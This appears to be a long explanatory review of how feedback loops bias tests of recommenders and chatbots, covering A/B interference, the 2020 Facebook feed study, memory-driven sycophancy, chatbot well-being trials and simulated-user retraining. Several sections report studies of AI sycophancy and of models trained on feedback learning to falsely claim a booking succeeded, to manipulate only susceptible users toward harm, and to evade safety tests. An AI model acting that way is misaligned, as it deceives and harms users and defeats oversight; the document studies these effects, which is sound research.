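Another approach is to keep users whose data affects each other's recommendations in the same group. In a cluster design, the company sorts users into clusters with similar tastes, such as countries, and assigns each cluster to one algorithm. Data still leaks between the groups wherever tastes overlap, as in the test that promoted recent content. But each algorithm can train on the full log, so the design doesn't add a new error by reducing the models' training data.

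Randomising by cluster makes estimates less precise. A test with 50 countries has 50 units to randomise, however many people live in them, and one unusual country can shift the result. In Brennan and colleagues' simulation, clustering reduced the error less than keeping each group's training data separate did, and gave wider margins of error.

In a switchback design, the company alternates all users between the old algorithm and the new one, running each for a set period. The two never run at the same time, but their data can still mix. If the platform in the video example spent a week on the new algorithm, the old one would begin the following week with a log full of reactions to new videos. To prevent this, the company would have to restore each algorithm's own model and log at every switch. People also carry over habits and half-made decisions. Li and colleagues describe a customer who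 sees a product under one algorithm and buys it under the other, so it's unclear which one led to the purchase. Demand also changes from week to week, so the company has to switch many times, in random order. Each switch exposes every user to an algorithm that may be worse.

### When the ordinary test still picks the better system

All these remedies have drawbacks, so it would be useful to know when a company can do without them. Li and colleagues asked when an ordinary test with pooled data gets the size of the effect wrong but still identifies the better version.

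They studied bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options with unknown average rewards and have to balance trying uncertain options (exploring) with using the best one found so far (exploiting). An algorithm's regret after *T* choices is

*R* = *T* × *μ*\* − (total reward received)

where *μ*\* is the average reward of the best option. In the video example, *μ*\* is 0.6. After 10,000 views, the old algorithm alone has an expected regret of 1,000 satisfied viewers, and the new one has 100.

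The simplest bandit algorithm, the greedy algorithm, always picks the option with the best average so far. Suppose it starts by showing one old video and one new video. There is a 20% chance that the viewer likes the old one and dislikes the new one. New videos then have an average of 0%, and the average for old videos will always be higher, so the algorithm never shows a new video again. Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to *T*.

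When a greedy algorithm shares data with one that keeps trying new videos, the shared data corrects the greedy algorithm's mistakes. Li and colleagues prove that the greedy algorithm's expected regret in this setting stays below a fixed limit, however long the test runs. The exploring algorithm's regret keeps growing because some of the videos it tries are worse. In a long enough test, the greedy algorithm therefore looks better on average, although it would do much worse alone.

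An algorithm that explores too much doesn't get this kind of help. One family that Li and colleagues studied picks at random with probability

min(1, *C* / *n*^(1−*α*))

where *n* is the number of reactions in the log, *C* is a constant and *α* (another exponent, between 0 and 1) sets how slowly exploration declines. Alone, an algorithm with an *α* of 0 has a regret that grows like log *T*, and one with an *α* of 0.5 has a regret that grows like √*T*. Between 10,000 and 1,000,000 choices, the first grows by half and the second becomes ten times as large. Pooling the data doesn't change this order, because most of the second algorithm's regret comes from its own unnecessary random picks, which it continues to make whatever the log contains. The same holds for a family of algorithms that favour options they have seldom tried.

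The ordinary test can therefore be expected to pick the better algorithm under these conditions:

- The worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much. If it explores too little, the test tends to pick the wrong one.
- Everyone has the same tastes, so a lesson from one user applies equally to the next.
- The groups affect each other only through the data, not through friends or limited stock.
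- The test is long, and the company is interested in the average over many such tests. A single short test can still go wrong by chance.

The proofs cover particular families of algorithms, and real algorithms may differ in other ways. In one simulation, Li and colleagues gave two algorithms starting estimates of different accuracy. The better algorithm still performed better with pooled data, but by a smaller margin, because the shared data corrected the other's errors. Such a test could mislead a company that needs to know whether an improvement justifies its cost, even if it correctly identifies the better algorithm.

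A company often doesn't know in advance why one algorithm is worse. Li and colleagues propose a warning sign for companies that move users to a new version in steps, as is common. At each step, the company calculates the average outcome across both groups. If this average gets worse as more users move to the algorithm that looks better, the test may have picked the wrong winner.

The average may not get worse until nearly all users have the same algorithm. In the video example, moving viewers from an even split to 99% on the old algorithm would raise average satisfaction slightly, from 59.5% to 59.99%, as long as the remaining 1% explored enough. Satisfaction would drop only when the exploring group became too small or disappeared. In Li and colleagues' simulation of a greedy algorithm, the average got sharply worse only when about 96% of users had it, so a company that stopped at 50% would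 see no warning.

### Facebook's feed in the 2020 election

A test can also mislead if the platform changes one of the algorithms partway through. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with consenting Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the US presidential election. One group saw the newest posts first, while the control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the control group's feed than in the chronological one. The experiment found no significant difference in political attitudes after three months.

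During the experiment, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to its usual algorithm to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes, so readers might conclude that Facebook's normal algorithm limits misinformation. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% during the period from 3 November to the following March.

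About 40 of the experiment's 91 days came before 3 November. If the emergency changes caused the whole 24% drop and affected only the algorithmic feed, the gap between the feeds would have been very roughly 32% without those changes, instead of 41%. The normal algorithm would still have shown people less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed did.

The true figure could be higher or lower than 32%. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news sites with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with repeated violations. A surge in false election claims may also have hidden part of the effect of Meta's changes, so the normal algorithm's advantage would be smaller than 32%. But people who see fewer false stories also share fewer, so the changes may have reduced false stories in the chronological feed too. In that case, they would have widened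 the gap between the feeds by less.

The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They agreed that readers shouldn't apply the result to other periods, but maintained that their overall conclusions stood. They had already warned in their paper that a different ranking algorithm might give different results.

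This is a reasonable defence of the experiment but not of the broader claims people based on it. Both groups used Facebook during the same weeks, so random assignment still gives a fair comparison between the two feeds as they were at the time. But readers warned only that results might differ under another algorithm wouldn't know that the algorithm did change halfway through the study.

It's unclear how much the academic researchers knew. Meta, which had funded the study and supplied 12 of its authors, told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could change its feed to influence a study, because platforms don't have to register changes to their algorithms the way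 researchers have to register their plans in advance. They don't accuse Meta of doing this.

A frozen control would have kept the comparison stable but left some people without protection against false claims during a disputed election. A dated list of the changes would have been safer and nearly as useful, because researchers could have compared the two groups separately before and after each major change. The exact timing of most of the 63 changes still isn't public.

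Even with a stable algorithm, the experiment couldn't have shown what would happen if all of Facebook switched to a chronological feed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a study of Twitter's feeds, explains that a ranking algorithm changes what people write by rewarding some kinds of posts. The Facebook experiment's chronological group still read posts by people writing for the algorithm. As in the video example, the measured effect differs from the wanted one, but here the groups share authors instead of training data.

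Researchers can do part of this work without depending on the platform. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 participants for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. Because they did the reordering themselves, they knew exactly how it was done. But X still supplied the posts and could have changed how it selected them at any time.

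## Volunteers followed for weeks: memory, agreement and well-being

A chatbot with a memory can change how it responds to one person while using the same weights for everyone. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how consenting volunteers' chat histories changed a model's answers. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how consenting volunteers changed during a month of using ChatGPT. Neither study can show whether a chatbot that grows more agreeable leads its user to confide in it more, which in turn makes it more agreeable.

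### The same questions, with and without a history

Jain and colleagues recruited students who already used chatbots regularly, and 38 students from 11 US colleges completed the study. For about two weeks, they used a website running GPT 4.1 Mini instead of their usual chatbot. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 messages spread over 10 different days.

The researchers then put ten fixed requests for advice to five models. The requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and in all ten cases the forum had decided that they had. In one, a traveller goes to a free hotel and leaves a friend, who has no visa, in a noisy airport. ChatGPT had shortened the posts and removed details such as age and gender, so that any of the students could plausibly have asked them. Each model answered under four conditions:

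- with the question alone
- after synthetic conversations about facts and writing tasks, as long as the participant's own history
- after the participant's real conversations
- with a memory profile, which summarised what those conversations revealed about the participant, and an instruction to personalise the reply.

A reply counted as agreement if it didn't even hint that the person had done something wrong. GPT-4o classified the replies, and its labels matched the majority vote of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

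| Model | Agreement, question alone | Change with real history, in points | Change with memory profile, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini's rate of agreement rose from 30% to about 75%. GPT 5.1's result suggests that a model can have a memory without becoming more agreeable. The changes come from a regression that let the effect vary with gender and politics, so strictly they describe only the eight of 38 participants who were neither men nor liberals. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics.

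### Is it the memory or the instruction?

Much of the effect of a long history seems to come from its length. The synthetic conversations contained nothing about the participants, yet raised agreement by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Llama's figures are the least reliable, because it produced gibberish after many of the long conversations. The researchers discarded 55% of its synthetic histories and 38% of its real ones.

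The results for memory profiles are harder to interpret. For three of the models, a profile briefly summarising the user's conversations raised agreement far more than the full conversations did. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. They didn't test a blank profile or a stranger's, which would have separated the two effects.

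*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses mismatched profiles as a control. It asks a model each question with no profile, with the matching person's profile, and with the profile of someone as different from that person as possible. If the mismatched profile raises agreement just as much as the matching one, the model isn't tailoring its answer to what it has stored about the user.

Other researchers have also found that stored memories increase sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) used synthetic conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. Across three memory systems and five models, memory led to more sycophancy than the plain chat history did, and the step that extracts memories from the conversation added substantially to that sycophancy. One possible reason is that a summary keeps the user's opinion and drops the discussion around it. *OP-Bench* (2026) found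 more deferential and agreeing wording in replies when memory was on.

Questions with known answers, like those in *Recalling Too Well*, avoid a weakness in the Reddit test. One of Jain's ten scenarios asks whether it's wrong to want some quiet time after work. Many people would say no, and the forum had judged a longer post whose details may be missing from the short version. An agreement rate of 73% therefore doesn't mean that 73% of the advice was bad. The change in the rate is better evidence, because whether someone should have left a friend at an airport doesn't depend on what they asked a chatbot last week. This fits the definition of memory-induced sycophancy in *PersistBench* (2026), in which stored beliefs or traits influence an answer that should be independent of them.

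The human check on GPT-4o's verdicts also left out replies written with a memory profile, which showed the largest changes. The annotators read replies to the question alone and replies that followed a real history.

Participants themselves judged a second kind of sycophancy by rating how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. They did not know which explanation in each pair a model had written with access to their history. On average, history made no significant difference. Explanations matched participants' views more closely when the model could guess their politics accurately. GPT 4.1 Mini guessed at least roughly right for 71% of participants, and Claude for 45%. Guessing accuracy was not randomised, so this result is only a correlation.

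### A month with ChatGPT

Fang and colleagues, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, studied the people instead. They gave participants ChatGPT accounts and asked them to use them for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions:

- text only
- a voice with a neutral, professional manner
- a voice with a more engaging manner.

They also randomly assigned each person to personal topics, practical topics or no set topic, which made nine conditions. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, such as compulsive use. A companion paper, Phang, Lampe and colleagues' *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), gives more detail. Memory was on in both the text and voice versions, so the trial didn't test the effect of memory.

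The trial's best evidence about causes comes from comparing the randomly assigned groups, and the revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. With 981 people divided among three versions, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two of them, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

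The first version of the paper presented voice more favourably, reporting that among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the assigned condition can affect how long people use ChatGPT. Among the heaviest-using tenth of participants, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set topic. Comparing only people with equal use therefore no longer compares the randomly assigned groups, and people who spend an hour a day typing may differ from those who spend an hour talking.

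The trial's most widely applicable finding is that people who used ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. The correlation between time spent and change in contact with others was −0.217, so time spent accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change (0.217² ≈ 0.05). Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends. But people whose friends were away that month may also have turned to the chatbot, and an illness could have caused both more use and less contact.

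Loneliness fell slightly on average over the month, as did contact with other people. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, loneliness fell over the semester even among those without the app, though it fell faster among those who had it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, gave their control group word games so that both groups had a daily activity.

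### Trials that switched memory on and off

Phang and colleagues wrote that they would vary memory if they ran the study again. Two larger trials have since randomised it.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomized whether the model could see a person's earlier conversations and how strongly it behaved like a friend. Memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

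In the first session, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the more distant ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. A developer who retrains a model on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much people will like a friendly chatbot a month later. People who had the friendlier versions also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and a month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

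Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, ran a shorter trial at Google DeepMind. Over five days, 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot that had summaries of their earlier sessions, a profile from a survey, or no personal information. All three groups felt closer to the chatbot over time, but neither kind of personalisation increased that closeness or made people accept impossible suggestions more often.

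People shared more personal details as the days went on, with an increase of about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 with memory. If the difference between the groups is real, memory encourages people to give the system more to remember. But this was one of many exploratory comparisons, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they made.

In the first session, when the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember, people in that group were already less inclined to follow their chatbot's advice than people in the control group were, by about a third of a standard deviation. Akbulut and colleagues think this may be because the memory group's chatbot had instructions to personalise and the control group's did not. A comparison of memory on with memory off can therefore include the effect of such instructions, as may have happened with Jain's profiles.

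People can also value a chatbot's memory when it changes little else. *MEM-STRESS* (2026) tested a version of a stress-management chatbot that remembered data from a wearable device. About 41% of the people who had this version praised its memory or use of data, and they wrote more about their bodies but didn't use significantly more words about distress or emotion.

### Why two half-measurements don't make a loop

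Suppose that each extra unit of confiding makes a chatbot's replies more agreeable by *a* units, and each extra unit of agreement leads a person to confide *b* units more. If something outside the loop, such as a bad week, makes a person confide one unit more, the total increase is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1 / (1 − *ab*)

as long as *ab* is less than 1. If *a* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.4, the loop turns one unit into 1.25. If either is zero, there is no loop, however large the other is.

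The two 2025 studies can't provide values for *a* and *b*. Jain and colleagues compared agreement with and without a history, but didn't measure how agreement changed as people confided more. They also couldn't measure how the advice replies affected participants, who never received them. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness and dependence, but didn't vary how agreeable the memory made ChatGPT. Even correct values of *a* and *b* from separate studies could mislead, because the people who confide most may not be those most affected by agreement.

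### A trial that would measure both sides

To measure the loop, researchers have to break it for some people and leave it intact for others. In a two-month trial, everyone could use the same chatbot without a memory for the first week, while software quietly writes notes about them. The researchers would then assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Notes the chatbot receives from week 2 | What a comparison with the first group shows |
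|---|---|---|
| Updating memory | All notes so far | |
| Frozen memory | Notes from week 1 only | The effect of letting the memory keep changing |
| No memory | None | The whole effect of the memory |
| No chatbot | None (a daily word game instead) | The effect of using a chatbot with a memory |

The three chatbots should have the same instructions, so that they differ only in their notes. The frozen memory serves the same purpose as a frozen control, but with the notes held constant instead of the weights.

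Software should keep writing notes in the frozen and no-memory groups too, without passing them to the chatbot. Participants would have to know this in advance. At the end of each week, the researchers would give everyone's latest notes to an isolated copy of the model and ask it the same fixed questions, to measure the feedback loop through the model's answers. If notes from the updating group produce more agreement than the unused notes from the frozen group, the changing memory has altered what people say in a way that makes the chatbot more agreeable.

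The copy should answer each question once without notes, once with the person's notes, and once with an invented person's notes of the same length. Some questions should have known answers, and some should ask for advice. Neither the questions nor the replies should reach the participants or enter their notes. Human graders who don't know which notes the copy had should check a sample of replies from every condition.

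The researchers would give participants Fang's questionnaires every week and again a month after the trial. Before and after the trial, they should also ask participants to judge some of their own dilemmas without the chatbot's help. If people in the updating group become quicker to excuse their own behaviour, a more agreeable chatbot may have changed their judgement as well as their mood.

The design wouldn't separate all the possible causes. An updating memory also contains more recent facts, so people might confide more because the chatbot is more useful. Researchers could test this by removing opinions and feelings from some of the saved notes, leaving only facts, and asking the model the test questions again.

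### Dropout, sample size, chat logs and model updates

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in Fang's trial finished it. Dropout this high can hide harm. If a chatbot's memory upset 50 of the 500 people given it, all 50 left, and the other 450 felt the same as the control group, the final questionnaires would show no effect. Equal dropout in every group is reassuring but doesn't rule this out, because different kinds of people may leave each group. Researchers should keep paying people to answer questionnaires after they stop using the chatbot, and analyse everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to.

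Dropout can be low. Kirk and colleagues kept 89% of their participants for four weeks, and Akbulut and colleagues lost fewer than 10% over five days. For the four-group trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, about 390 people would have to finish in each group. That means enrolling roughly 1,800 people in total at Kirk's completion rate, or 4,100 at Fang's. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

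Asking more test questions can't replace recruiting more people. Jain and colleagues collected up to 1,140 replies per model for each kind of history, but those replies were based on the histories of 38 students. Average effects can also miss the people most at risk, since Phang and colleagues found that a small number of users accounted for most of the emotional conversations. Researchers could recruit additional heavy users and randomise them separately, but would have to identify them by their use before the trial, because their assigned group may affect how much they use the system during it.

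Chat logs from such a trial would be highly sensitive. Jain and colleagues promised to publish only aggregate results, told participants that OpenAI would also process their messages, and let them remove any exchange from the study. Six people removed a total of 14 of the roughly 3,400 messages, which hardly affected the data. Some participants may have taken private questions elsewhere. A memory profile needs at least as much protection as the log, because it gathers the most revealing details in one place. It may also describe friends and partners who never joined the study. If a participant asks for deletion, the researchers have to delete the conversations, the profile, its weekly copies and the test replies based on it.

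The model may change during a trial, as ChatGPT's users found with the GPT-4o update. If an update reaches every group at once, comparisons between the groups remain fair, but week-to-week changes become hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues used a dated version of GPT 4.1 Mini, and Kirk and colleagues used an open model, Llama 3.1, which its developer couldn't change remotely.

Researchers who have to use a commercial product can still keep model updates from affecting their tests of the system. Because the notes are text, they can save each week's notes and give all of them to one version of the model on the same day. Differences between the results for a person's week 2 and week 8 notes then can't come from an update to the model that answers the test questions. An update could still have changed the conversations that produced the notes, and participants can't repeat week 2 with the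 newer version.

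## Simulated users: a year of learning in the laboratory

A simulated user is a program, usually a language model playing a customer, that gives an AI system tasks and reacts to the results. Unlike a person, it can go through the same week more than once. In a November 2026 study, Kongsilp used simulated users to retrain small models each night of simulated time, in 127 runs that covered up to a year.

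Models that chose their own training examples improved for about a week and then lost most of their gains. Models that learned from users' reactions did well only when users could see the result and a filter could separate approval from politeness. Even those gains faded within two months.

### One simulated day

Most of the runs used a language model with 600 million parameters and WebShop, a simulated online shop, in a version with 1,000 products. Each day went like this:

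1. The model tried 30 shopping requests. An attempt ended when it bought something or had taken 15 steps.
2. The simulated user reacted in words or said nothing.
3. A judge decided which attempts should become lessons.
4. Overnight, the software trained the model's adapter to imitate those attempts.
5. In the morning, the model took an exam of 50 fixed requests that it never trained on.

WebShop scores each attempt from 0 to 1 by how well the purchase matches the request. Kongsilp logged these scores and counted anything below 0.5 as a failure, but showed them to the model only when they served as the judge. The exam score is the average over the 50 requests, multiplied by 100.

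The first experiment compared four judges with no training at all, with five runs planned for each. All the models started at about 13.

| Who chose the lessons | What the choice was based on | Average exam score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring | The true outcome | 63 |
| A fixed rule | The simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27 |
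| The model itself | The same, plus the user's words | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | | 14 |

The untrained models served as a frozen control. Their score barely moved, so the improvement in the other groups came from training.

### Why the models that judged themselves got worse

After a week, the self-judging models averaged 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. By day 14, every one had fallen below its day-7 score. Kongsilp then ran five models with the user's words for a full year. Their average peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three models at 0. A model trained on true successes scored 61 on the last day. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning didn't prevent the decline.

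Nearly all that the models learned, and later lost, was to finish the purchase. Before training, they bought something in 19% of exam tasks, and those purchases scored 67 out of 100 on average. After two weeks of training on true successes, they bought something in 99% of tasks, with an average score of 63. Since a task without a purchase scores 0, the exam score is roughly

- before: 0.19 × 67 ≈ 13
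- after: 0.99 × 63 ≈ 62.

The models became no better at choosing products. A single habit of this kind may be unusually easy to learn from a few examples and to lose after a few bad ones, so subtler skills may not change as quickly.

The groups also differed in whether the model could retry. When any judge other than the true outcome rejected an attempt, the model got a second try, and a successful retry gave it extra training material. Kongsilp didn't test self-judging without retries, so the retries could account for part of the decline.

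### Politeness mistaken for success

A model can rely on a separate reader instead of judging itself. The reader is a small fixed model that sees the user's request and reaction but not the work. Kongsilp built three versions. When the user reacted plainly to each result, the first version's runs averaged 40 on day 14, after at most seven lessons.

The next experiment made the user more lifelike. When the model bought nothing, the user gave up half the time, repeated the request 30% of the time and otherwise said nothing. A randomly chosen personality, such as blunt or very polite, adjusted these odds, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote the user's messages. When users gave up, they often thanked the model warmly for trying.

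The second version read leniently and mistook some of these goodbyes for praise. Two of its five runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14. The other three accepted five failed attempts between them on the first night, each followed by warm thanks. They then fell to between 0 and 3 and never recovered. Their models bought almost nothing, so nearly all their later lessons were failures too.

A reader can cause this with only a few mistakes, because an untrained model fails so often. It buys nothing in about 24 of the first day's 30 attempts, and the user gives up in about 12 of those. The lenient reader mistook 15.8% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, which suggests very roughly two false lessons on the first night. Each false lesson could outweigh several good ones, because every step counted as a training example and a failure could run to 15 steps, while a success took three or four.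 When Kongsilp gave every lesson equal weight and trained only after five new lessons, two of five runs still collapsed.

The third version, a strict reader, scores a reaction only after classifying it as a clear verdict on the result. In a test on recorded reactions, it misread only 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success. The test somewhat favours this reader, because Kongsilp built it after seeing the lenient reader fail, and its labelling guide included a goodbye almost identical to one from the failed runs.

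Four of the strict reader's five runs scored 53–60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by models trained on true successes. The fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. The other four fell to 36–44 by day 30 and 9–22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for models trained on true successes. This scarcity of lessons may explain the decline, but Kongsilp leaves the cause open. Limiting a model to two true successes a day would test this explanation.

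### Customers who couldn't see the result

WebShop's simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. For the last experiment, Kongsilp used τ²-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. Gemini 3 Flash played the customers. They saw the conversation but not the company's database, which shows whether the agent did what they asked. In one case, a customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and the conversation became a lesson.

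The strict reader interpreted these customers correctly, since their thanks were sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of exam tasks to 4% in 30 days. The smaller ones fell from 21% to 15%.

Even before training, the reader found approval more often after failed airline tasks (30%) than after successful ones (6%). Some airline tasks require the agent to refuse a request that breaks the rules, and customers probably don't thank an agent for refusing.

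Training on true successes also lowered the overall score, from 23% to 13% for the larger models. About three-quarters of their lessons came from the airline, where the models succeeded most often. Their airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while their score for the phone company, which they never practised on, fell from 32% to 10%. This is weak evidence that learning from successes narrows a model's skills, because each group had only three runs and there was no untrained group.

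### What a correlation of −0.81 means

To find out what went with a good result, Kongsilp pooled the first 14 days of 97 WebShop runs. Each run got one rank for the share of its lessons that were failures and another for its day-14 exam score. The correlation between the two sets of ranks is

*ρ* = cov(*R*, *S*) / (*σ*ᴿ × *σ*ˢ)

where *R* and *S* are the ranks, cov is their covariance and each *σ* is a standard deviation. A *ρ* of −1 would mean that runs with more failures among their lessons always scored lower. The result was −0.81, or −0.61 without the runs that trained on true successes, all of which had no failures and scored 60–63.

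Kongsilp calls the correlation partly circular. If a run collapses on day 3 for some unrelated reason, almost every lesson the model accepts afterwards will be a failure, because it no longer succeeds at anything. Those failures then count toward the correlation even though they didn't cause the collapse.

The first night gives better evidence, because all the models start with about the same skill. In 20 runs, one of the three readers chose the lessons. Seven of these runs accepted a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended at 0–3. None of the other 13 ended that low. I find this fairly convincing, though Kongsilp didn't assign the failures at random. A direct test would give many copies of one model the same first lessons and add one failed attempt for half of them.

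### Simulated approval and susceptible users

Kongsilp's models were thanked even though they had failed. Models in a study two years earlier had learned to elicit undeserved approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, November 2024) trained the now-obsolete Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. It used KTO, the same method as the later study of poisoned votes, over several rounds.

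In one setting, the model had a tool for booking travel that always returned an error the user couldn't see. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when the model admitted the error, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lie, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

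In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. The researchers made a small share of the users susceptible, meaning that they approved of replies that encouraged the harmful behavior. Text about each user's background included clues to whether they were susceptible, such as a description of someone as easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and gave the others appropriate advice.

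A simplified example with 100 users shows why. Suppose 98 approve only of honest advice and two approve only of encouragement. A model gets 98 approvals if it gives everyone honest advice and two if it gives everyone encouragement. If it tells the users apart and gives each what they approve of, it gets all 100, so training rewards it for doing so.

Ordinary safety tests did not detect the change. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity, which don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training data improved test scores but barely reduced the harmful advice.

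These results show what training can do with such users, but not how common they are or whether real conversations identify them so clearly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they had no real users, and say that collecting real feedback would have been costly and might have been unethical. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-4o update suggested that training on real users' ratings can increase flattery, but not that a model singles out susceptible people.

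Developers now have more reason to take the problem seriously, because they are starting to train assistants on simulated users' approval. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators that rate each reply from 1 to 5 before answering it. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as assistants trained with a separate judge, using less than half the computation. There is still a lot of room for reward hacking, because the largest simulator's ratings had a correlation of only 0.45 with the ratings the researchers treated as correct, which a Gemini model had inferred from real users' messages.

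### Who taught OpenClaw-RL?

Wang and colleagues present *OpenClaw-RL* as a way to train an agent "simply by talking", but the feedback in their test of personal agents came from simulated users. A language model, Qwen3-32B, played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher working on school maths problems. Dong and colleagues used text games with no users, real or simulated.

The three characters had simple preferences. The student disliked bold text and numbered lists, the teaching assistant wanted comments of at least 100 tokens, and the teacher wanted phrases such as "well done!" The researchers counted how many sessions the agent needed before its first reply met a character's preference three times in a row. The agent needed 10.3 sessions on average when the three characters shared a model and 15.0 when each had their own. A memory tool that did not change the weights needed 15.1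 sessions with separate models, so retraining was faster than the tool only when the characters shared a model.

The program that turned reactions into rewards had instructions to count it as a success when a user said thanks or moved on to something else. That was safe here because the simulated users had instructions to keep asking for changes until they were satisfied. With Kongsilp's more lifelike shoppers, the same rule would have rewarded failures.

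The simulated student's goal is also unclear. The paper describes a student trying to hide the use of AI, but the printed instructions describe one who wants to understand the homework, and they tell the character not to ask for concealment.

### What simulation makes possible

A simulation can record the true outcome of every attempt. This is how Kongsilp found that 80% of the accepted customer-service lessons were failures, although a company that saw only its customers' gratitude would have thought its agent was doing well.

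Repetition matters just as much. The lenient reader's five runs used the same method, but two ended with scores of 55 and 57 and the other three ended near zero. A single run could have led researchers to conclude either that the method worked or that it was useless. Researchers can seldom repeat the whole process many times in studies with real people, such as Cornell's games.

Simulation also lets researchers study harm without causing it. For example, it would be unethical to train a chatbot to encourage drug use in real people to find out whether it can identify those who are susceptible.

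### How closely simulated users match real ones

These experiments all depend on simulated users whose behaviour the researchers chose. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were more cooperative and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

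People also judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations to be successful. This supports Kongsilp's finding that customers can be satisfied with a failure, but it also casts some doubt on what counts as a failure. The official check accepts only one final state of the database, although a customer may be happy with another solution, and later audits have found faults in the tasks and scoring. Some of the "failures" that Kongsilp's reader accepted on τ²-bench may therefore have been reasonable outcomes.

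A simulated user can know more than the person it imitates. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief, and had simulators write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. A GPT-based simulator pushed back after 27.1% of each, and its pushback depended mainly on whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a mistaken belief, the simulator objected 58% of the time and real users 12%. Two simulators based on Claude models responded to disagreement much as real users did, but pushed back far more often overall. Language models made all the classifications behind these figures, so the exact values are uncertain.

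A developer who trains an assistant with that GPT-based simulator would probably see less sycophancy than one who trains it with real users, because the simulator objects to flattering errors that most people let pass.

An agent's success rate also depends on which model plays the customer, varying by up to nine percentage points in *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). In the paper's study with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, simulated users substituted least well for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. A test that relies on simulated users could miss problems that affect these groups most.

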